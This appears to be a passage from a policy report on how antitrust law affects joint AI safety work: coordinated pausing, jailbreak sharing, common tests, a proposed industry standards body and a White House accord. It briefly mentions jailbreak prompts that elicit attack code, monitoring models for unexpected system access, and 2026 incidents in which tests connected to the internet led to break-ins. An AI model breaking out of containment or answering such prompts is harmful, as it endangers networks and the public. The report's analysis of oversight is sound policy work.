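An outside auditor can examine two competing developers without any agreement between them, but most other joint safety work requires rivals to agree on something. Agreements between rivals are the main target of competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. For example, the three leading developers might agree to delay their next models by six months. They would be a cartel if they did this to keep selling their old models undisturbed, but many people would call the delay responsible if they had found that the new models could help someone make a biological weapon. In both cases customers would wait six months, and the companies would probably say the delay was for safety.

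### Two tests for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts have developed two tests. Felstead (2026) explains how the tests apply to AI developers in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* and, at greater length, in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

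Agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide up customers are illegal "per se", or outright, and agreements to limit output usually are too. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the competitors' reasons for it are no defence. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Safety can count under the rule of reason, but probably only in some forms. A safer model is a better product, so a joint test that helps customers recognise one can benefit competition. It is much harder to argue that the public is safer when companies compete less. The National Society of Professional Engineers tried this when it defended its ban on members bidding against each other on price, claiming that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of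 Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling arguably stops officials from weighing safety against lost competition at all.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and customers can all bring antitrust cases. Customers who win can collect three times their losses. Suppose a court found that a six-month delay had made a subscription worth $5 a month less to 10 million people. They would have lost $300 million, and the companies would owe them $900 million.

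### The missing guidelines

Until 2024, companies could consult guidelines on how the two federal agencies would judge a joint project. The guidelines, issued in 2000, set out "safety zones" in which officials presumed a project was lawful. One zone covered partners with no more than 20 per cent of a market between them. Another covered joint research when at least three independent projects could compete with it. Felstead doubts that these zones would help the leading AI developers, presumably because so few companies compete at the frontier. But the guidelines also explained how officials would assess projects outside the zones.

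The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, arguing that they relied on outdated policy and didn't reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. According to *The "Safety" Cartel*, from the newsletter AI Central, the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines from February to May 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the update as still under way in July, and in mid-November several of the Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety work. In December, the Justice Department published a memo on companies' use of AI. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, says it deals with internal controls and criminal misconduct, so it doesn't appear to provide the guidance the experts wanted.

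### Sharing a jailbreak

If developer A sends developer B a prompt that gets both companies' models to write attack code, a regulator would ask whether the message also reveals commercial plans. B could use A's launch date, for example, to judge how long it can wait before improving its own model.

The 2014 statement on cyber threats, which helps banks share warnings, covers technical details but not prices, costs, customers or business plans. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act goes further by exempting these technical exchanges from antitrust law when companies make them for cybersecurity purposes. Felstead sees some merit in applying the same wording to AI safety research. The wording fits attack code well, but it may not cover a prompt that gets a model to explain nerve agents, because such a prompt doesn't obviously threaten a computer system.

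A can lower its risk by sending only the prompt, its effect and the fix, and by leaving the exchange to security staff who have no say over prices or release dates. Mondaq also advises companies to consider whom an arrangement excludes. For example, if the Frontier Model Forum's members withheld serious warnings from a small competitor, that competitor might complain that they had made its product less safe than theirs.

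Exchanges about distillation are riskier, because companies may need to identify suspicious customers. If three developers used one list to cut off the same customer, they could face a claim that they organised a boycott. In April 2026, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to comment on the exchange between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) quotes him saying that such information sharing is "something that we monitor".

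### Agreeing on a common test

A common test can favour those who write it, even though it doesn't limit what anyone sells. Suppose the largest developers design a biological weapons test that takes 5,000 hours of expert time. Google could easily afford this, but a start-up might not, and customers might avoid the start-up's model because it has no score. One of the Chamber's experts warns of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Cohere, a Canadian developer, has made a similar complaint about the leading American labs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Cohere's chief executive, who accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes "who writes them".

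A regulator would therefore ask who designed the test, whether smaller companies had a say, and whether a cheaper version would detect the same danger. The companies can reduce the risk by publishing drafts, letting outside experts settle disputes, and leaving each developer free to run other tests. They should also let each company decide what to do about its score. US law gives some protection to joint testing and standards organisations that stay within these limits.

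### Agreeing not to release until a test is passed

Suppose A and B now promise each other not to release any model that fails their common test. Each gives up some of its freedom to decide when to sell, which brings the agreement close to a limit on output. A regulator would ask why the companies need the promise when they could publish their scores and let customers, insurers and governments respond.

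The companies might reply that the promise is part of a useful joint project. Under the ancillary restraints doctrine, courts can apply the rule of reason to a restriction that a genuine project needs, even if they would condemn the same restriction on its own. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* uses the doctrine to defend some joint purchasing and research between chemical companies. The doctrine would help A and B if they had built one model together, since partners must decide when their own product is ready. It helps less with models they develop separately, because the test works just as well without the promise.

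A certificate would be legally safer. A model would have to pass the test to carry the certificate, but developers could still sell models without one. Each developer could also announce its own release policy, as long as the policy didn't depend on what the other does. Both options would still let a careless company release a dangerous model, which A and B wanted to prevent. A law requiring every developer to pass the test would prevent this, and obeying it wouldn't violate antitrust law.

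### Agreeing to pause training

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, pauses work on similar models, and withholds related research. The other developers then hear about the failure and do the same. They all investigate the danger, take precautions, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

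The proposal has four versions, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | What makes companies pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure, with no promises | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to commission outside tests, report failures and pause | High, because a court may condemn it outright as a limit on output |
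| Mutual auditor | Each company's own contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails | Substantial, though independent and objective tests give the companies an argument for the rule of reason |
| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | None for pauses that the law requires |

A regulator would want to know why B must stop when A's model has failed. If both companies train their models in the same way, B's probably has the same fault. If B uses a different method and its model has passed the test, the pause mainly protects A from losing customers to B. Both companies might also welcome a break from competing because it would reduce their spending. If each spends $1 billion a month on training, a three-month pause could save them up to $6 billion in total while subscribers keep paying for the old models.

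Three steps would each lower the risk: naming the dangerous capability in advance, limiting the pause to models that probably share it, and setting a date when the pause ends unless the auditor finds a reason to extend it. The analogy Felstead suggests between the auditor's version and college sports is weak. The Supreme Court judged restrictions in college sports under the rule of reason because teams cannot play each other without agreed rules, whereas AI companies already sell models without any agreement to pause.

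Even the voluntary version becomes risky if public statements turn into promises. In 2018, for example, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious rival were in the lead, it would stop competing with that rival and start helping it. As Felstead points out, OpenAI can decide alone to stop competing, but the rival would have to accept its help, and the two may then have an agreement.

Legal risk can be higher at a lower one of Himmelman's levels. Two companies that lend each other testers are cooperating, and they can usually do so lawfully if they protect commercial secrets. If they only promise to pause, they are coordinating, which is one level lower, but the legal risk is much greater because each company has given up a decision it would otherwise make alone.

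### European law

EU law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts some that promote technical progress if consumers share the benefit, the restriction is necessary and enough competition remains. A 2023 regulation applies this to joint research. According to its preamble, which Felstead quotes, such research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. A partnership between a company with good biologists and one with good testing software would fit this description, but an agreement between two companies merely to stop work would not. European enforcers also don't have to prove a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains, in a discussion of pricing software, that an exchange of information can be enough. A conversation about release dates could therefore be risky in Europe even without any promises.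 The EU's code of practice for AI largely avoids the problem, because each signatory makes its commitments to the public and the AI Office and sets its own limit on acceptable risk.

### Four proposed remedies

Felstead proposes four ways to make American law clearer, each based on something that already exists or did until recently.

| Remedy | Model | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
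| Protection for joint research | National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 | The rule of reason, damages limited to actual losses, and the possibility of recovering legal fees | Excludes agreements that limit what the partners sell |
| Protection for sharing warnings | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An exemption for exchanges about serious risks from frontier models | Doesn't clearly cover a promise to delay or pause |
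| Advance letters | The Justice Department's business review procedure | A statement of whether the department intends to sue over a particular plan | The department can decline to answer or change its mind |
| New guidance | The 2000 guidelines and the 2014 cyber statement | An explanation of how officials would judge safety work, perhaps with a safe harbour (conduct they promise not to challenge) | Customers can still sue, and a later administration can withdraw it |

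The research law already seems to cover two labs that design a jailbreak test together under a contract. Felstead proposes that Congress cover pauses by allowing limits on output that are demonstrably linked to a specific danger. Companies would have to agree on these limits through an open process, with a time limit and a way to review them.

Congress has taken more interest in protecting warnings between rivals. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report from September 2026, says lawmakers had added the exemption to the annual defence bill. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a broader exemption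 that also covers helping rivals address such risks, but would let the antitrust agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.

Companies can request the advance letters under existing law. A company describes its plan, and the Justice Department replies that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. Felstead suspects that labs have avoided the procedure because a refusal to say would leave them more exposed than before.

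Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could protect more than information sharing. It lets the president invite competitors to make an agreement that serves national defence. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* explains that the attorney general must find that the agreement is necessary and that its aim could not be achieved in a less restrictive way. President Trump has used this power for munitions and nuclear energy. A pause on models that could help build weapons might qualify, but the president would have to start the process, and in September Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

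### Requests for a waiver and a lawsuit

In his September essay calling for slower development, Dario Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations between labs. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver. Altman and Lehane don't necessarily disagree with Amodei about the law, because talks about a general slowdown most need legal protection, and Bloomberg reported that these talks seemed to concern safety work instead.

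On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, said the administration was considering updating the 2014 cyber guidance to cover threats from AI. He offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern, but none had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Bloomberg report in Spanish. Ferguson, by contrast, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies wanted to keep competitors out. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports.

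The day after Woodward spoke, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as xAI is now known. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, says the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The subscribers treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and they cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

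CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports the plaintiffs' argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. The 1978 engineers' case helps the plaintiffs if they can prove an agreement, but several executives may support the same idea without promising each other anything. Mathur-Ashton's *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in November to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, but that decision doesn't settle whether the companies made a deal.

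### How much does the law deter?

Anthropic told a US agency in 2024 that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how labs can work together on safety standards. Felstead argues that uncertainty alone can deter a cautious company, even from work that courts would probably allow. He suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 tests to released models for this reason. But neither company has said so, and a wish to protect secrets would explain the choice just as well.

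Critics think the companies exaggerate the problem. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says that genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Miller, a practising lawyer, also finds in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more collaboration than the argument over a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) and call the request for an exemption a ruse. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption, but many would welcome guidance or faster answers to companies that ask for advice.

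The critics are largely right about warnings and tests. The Forum's members exchanged jailbreaks, and OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests of each other's models. Both happened without an exemption, and no antitrust action over either is publicly known. Companies that were seriously worried could also have accepted Woodward's offer sooner. But he could speak only for the Justice Department, and the subscribers' lawsuit shows that a friendly official can't protect companies from being sued by their customers. Guidance might still persuade a judge, and it would require little of the government.

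A joint pause is different because it carries a real legal risk for companies, and the public has good reason to keep the law strict. An exemption broad enough to cover a pause over a biological weapons risk might also cover one that mainly saved the companies money, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart. If Congress instead gave a public body the power to order a pause, companies would need no exemption to comply, and the order could also bind developers that would never have joined a voluntary agreement.

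## A joint standards body and the White House accord

Congress has not given any public body the power to order a pause in AI development. In the autumn of 2026 the leading American developers turned to two weaker arrangements. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic worked on a self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI, and six companies signed a short voluntary accord with President Trump.

### How the plan became a private one

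Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body in July 2026, when he ran Google DeepMind. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes him as DeepMind's chair and reports that he gave up running Google's AI work in August and plans to spend more time on policy. By early September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with the other two companies, The Straits Times reported.

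Little else about the body is official. Most of the detail comes from a 24 September report in The Information, which cited unnamed people familiar with the plan. The body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA, and the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By 4 December they had not announced a launch, a chief executive or any rules.

The three companies originally wanted a body with federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of The Information's report. The White House then told the three companies to agree on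 standards among themselves before the government did more. If this is right, the private body is a fallback, and the government may still take it over later.

### Four reported functions

The authority would support outside testing of models before release and set the benchmarks used to decide which models need it. Each developer now mostly chooses its own tests, and the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic showed how much a result can depend on the tester's software. In a shared hacking test, every model would get the same tasks, tools and number of attempts, so officials and customers could compare the scores.

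The working group has not settled whether the authority should also run tests itself. The US government's testing centre already does some of this work, but some members of the group think it lacks the resources that testing frontier models now requires. A second testing body would add staff, but developers might have to give an unreleased model to two organisations, and the new body would probably lack the classified knowledge that makes government tests of weapons risks valuable.

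The second function is writing rules for reporting safety and security incidents. Developers' reporting delays varied widely in 2026, and a common rule could set one deadline for all of them. It could also require them to tell the organisation whose system a model had entered, as well as any regulator. The companies have not said what the deadline would be or who would receive the reports.

The authority would also spell out what developers must do to keep promises they have already made, many of which are vague. One company that promised an independent outside assessment might invite three people for six days and choose which records they see. Another that made the same promise might give a team laptops and office space for a year. Both could claim to have kept the promise until somebody defines "independent" and "assessment".

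Finally, the authority would accredit auditors and auditing firms. This resembles the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues want. But the companies that need audits would also have founded the body that decides who may do them, so they would have an interest in approving auditors they find easy to work with.

The people under discussion show how hard it is to find experts without ties to the developers. 李 reports that the possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the US testing centre. If Barnes took the post, she would advise the body that accredits METR, unless she left METR or stayed out of those decisions. Candidates for chief executive or chair include Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump; and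 Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

### What gives FINRA its power

The companies are modelling the authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. FINRA has three advantages that a purely private AI body would lack.

With few exceptions, federal law requires firms that trade securities for the public to join FINRA, so brokers cannot avoid its rules by staying out. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel its members, and an expelled firm can no longer do business with the public. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules after inviting public comment, and can overturn the penalties FINRA imposes. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA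 from expelling one brokerage before the SEC could review the decision. The court reasoned that FINRA, a private body, was probably exercising government power without enough supervision.

| | FINRA | The AI authority, as reported | The White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nearly all firms that trade securities for the public, by law | Undecided, but nobody has to join | Six companies that chose to sign |
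| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the business | Not set out | None |
| Public supervision | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | None planned | A White House task force meets the companies but cannot compel them |

Members could sign a contract allowing the AI authority to fine them, but they could also leave. Suppose a developer expects to earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model before it has passed the authority's tests. A $600 million fine would deter the developer if it had to pay, but a voluntary member could resign first and then release the model. The contract could require a year's notice, though fewer companies would join if leaving were harder. In practice, a voluntary body can hardly threaten a member with a penalty greater than the value of its membership.

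That worth could grow. If insurers charged more to cover models that had not passed the common tests, or if government departments refused to buy them, leaving would become expensive. State laws could have a similar effect. Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. If a state accepted only auditors accredited by the authority, developers would have to deal with the authority whether or not they had joined. Several bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports and testing before release, but none had become law by late November.

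One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would help. According to 李, this person thought companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies to address public worry. The Forum already exists to develop good practices, and three of its founders are behind the new plan. The authority would add something substantial if it could publish a failed test or withdraw an auditor's accreditation against a founder's wishes, but the reported details don't show whether it could.

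### What six companies signed

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed for their companies. The heads of Meta and Nvidia had opposed a government-backed regulator. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Forum, did not sign.

The accord describes four layers of control inside each company: technical controls on the models, a team to run them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from both the team and the auditor. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* notes that the 308-word text uses "should" throughout, names no auditors and sets no penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and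 police yourselves."

Most of this was not new to the leading developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised outside evaluators lasting access to their companies, which goes further than hiring an auditor. The accord may matter more for companies that had promised less. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg talked at the White House about several layers of auditing and controls, and about the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

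Two other sentences in the accord could prove more important than the four layers. In one, the companies promise to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". The Center for AI Safety suggests that this might serve as the antitrust waiver Amodei had requested, although such a statement does not bind the courts. According to the other, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" in time, so the accord could become the first draft of a law.

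### Deadlines without penalties

The administration followed up fairly quickly. Its AI task force adopted a charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned the president's council of science advisers to study cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological risks, and the control of models.

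On 3 December the task force met the six signatories and agreed dates for each layer. The table combines the accord's terms with the White House statement, as CNA and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quote it.

| Layer | What the company does | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Monitors models during training and use, including for unexpected access to computer systems | Publishes a timetable by 31 December 2026 and has minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
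| Internal team | Oversees the controls and deals with problems | In place by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Assesses the company's safety practices independently | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receives reports from the team and the auditor | "Will aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Readers can use the dates to check whether a company has done anything by the end of January, but not whether it has done it well. A company without an auditor had four weeks to find one, though there were very few and nobody had yet decided what qualifies an auditor. Six companies could hire auditors who each examine different things. The auditor also reports to the company's board, so customers may never learn what it found. The planned authority's work on accreditation and on the meaning of promises would help, but that work may never happen, and if it does, it will come after companies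 have hired their auditors.

About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued in an October open letter that voluntary commitments are not enough, as CNA reports in *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They want an international body to set standards for containing models that are good at cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents, with the register eventually made public. They also want developers to begin by keeping such models physically disconnected from outside networks. That rule would have prevented the 2026 break-ins that began in tests accidentally connected to the internet. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures, but a containment standard would still be useful in that case, since engineers write standards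 to prevent such failures.

### Slowing down together

The accord does not limit the pace of AI development, which had been the most disputed subject of the preceding months. Employees of AI companies had raised it in a letter in July. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic took the first step, which it could do alone, but the second depends on its competitors.

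Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call. According to Stan, Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down, and he asked for national and international standards. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI renewed their demands for tighter rules on 30 November and pointed to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short. Each company made those decisions alone, which shows that a developer will sometimes accept a delay without a promise from its rivals, at least when the model has alarmed its own staff.

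Zuckerberg disagreed. ETV Bharat reported in September that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's own delay of a model over safety and security concerns. He argues that a careful company can stop when it finds a problem, so companies without that problem need not stop. This works when the developer notices the fault in time, but it works less well if companies don't look hard enough for faults because they fear falling behind, which is the danger in the race models discussed earlier.

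Huang has questioned new AI regulation in general. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since developers that train fewer models need fewer of its chips. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and promised not to "stifle" the technology. According to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, his other reason is that the United States cannot let China take the lead.

These refusals matter because a joint slowdown gets harder with every company it needs. Suppose that, as in the stag hunt earlier in this report, joining is worthwhile only if success is more than two-thirds likely, and that the slowdown fails unless everyone joins. With one rival that is 90 per cent likely to join, slowing down is worthwhile. With four such rivals deciding independently, the chance that all of them join is about 66 per cent, just below the two-thirds threshold. If even one rival has publicly refused,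 the chance is close to zero.

The calculation assumes that a single holdout would defeat a slowdown, which is too strict if the holdout is well behind. The leaders could slow down for as long as it took that company to catch up. Likewise, if Chinese developers are a year behind, American companies could slow down for a few months and still lead. Amodei also supports tighter controls on China's access to chips, which would widen the gap if they worked. But no outsider can measure the gap precisely, and a government that fears losing the lead will tend to assume it is small. Trump's objection is therefore much stronger against a long slowdown without China than against a delay of weeks over a specific danger.

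### Would the largest firms write rules for themselves?

AI Central, an opinion newsletter, makes the most detailed case against both arrangements. The six signatories already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If Congress turns the accord into law, these companies will comply from the first day with rules they wrote themselves, while smaller competitors and developers of open models (which anyone can download and run) will have to build these safeguards from scratch. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC voiced the same suspicion when he spoke of "moat-digging".

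The cost argument is sound but limited. Much of the work costs the same whatever a company's revenue. If the four layers cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 20 per cent for one that takes in $100 million.

The accord's first layer also includes monitoring a model in use, which open-model developers cannot do however much they spend. OpenAI can monitor use because its customers' requests pass through its computers, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot see what people do with them on their own machines. A literal version of this rule would therefore amount to a ban on open release. That would suit companies that sell access to closed models, but it would also respond to a real danger, because nobody can switch off an open model after a criminal has downloaded it. A fair standard would have to address that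 danger by requiring stricter testing before release, which an open developer can do, instead of monitoring afterwards.

Supporters of the planned authority can reply that it would begin with the most capable models. 李 reports that Meta and many open-model developers are not expected to face the first round of evaluations, though they would if their models reached the threshold. A start-up with a modest model would therefore have no obligations. A model that can shut down a power grid is equally dangerous whether its developer has 50 employees or 50,000, so a complete exemption for small companies would be a mistake.

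But the authority would set the threshold itself, and some critics worry that open-model developers will have no part in writing standards that later bind them. This is the stronger version of the objection, because it holds even if every current member acts in good faith. People who have only worked on closed models may not foresee how a rule would affect open ones.

The companies' motives are harder to judge. They first asked for federal oversight and ended up with an accord that, as AI Central itself observes, is weaker than what any of them had publicly demanded. A company would prefer a binding law whether it mainly wanted to burden its competitors or was sincerely worried about the danger. The opponents have interests too, since Meta releases some of its models openly and Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone.

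FINRA's arrangement offers a way to deal with the problem without having to determine anyone's motives. Its members help write the rules, but a public agency publishes the drafts, hears objections from competitors and customers, and can reject the final version. Without a law, the AI authority could copy part of this by publishing its drafts, giving open-model developers votes on the threshold, and charging for tests in proportion to revenue, but it could not give a public agency the power to reject its rules.
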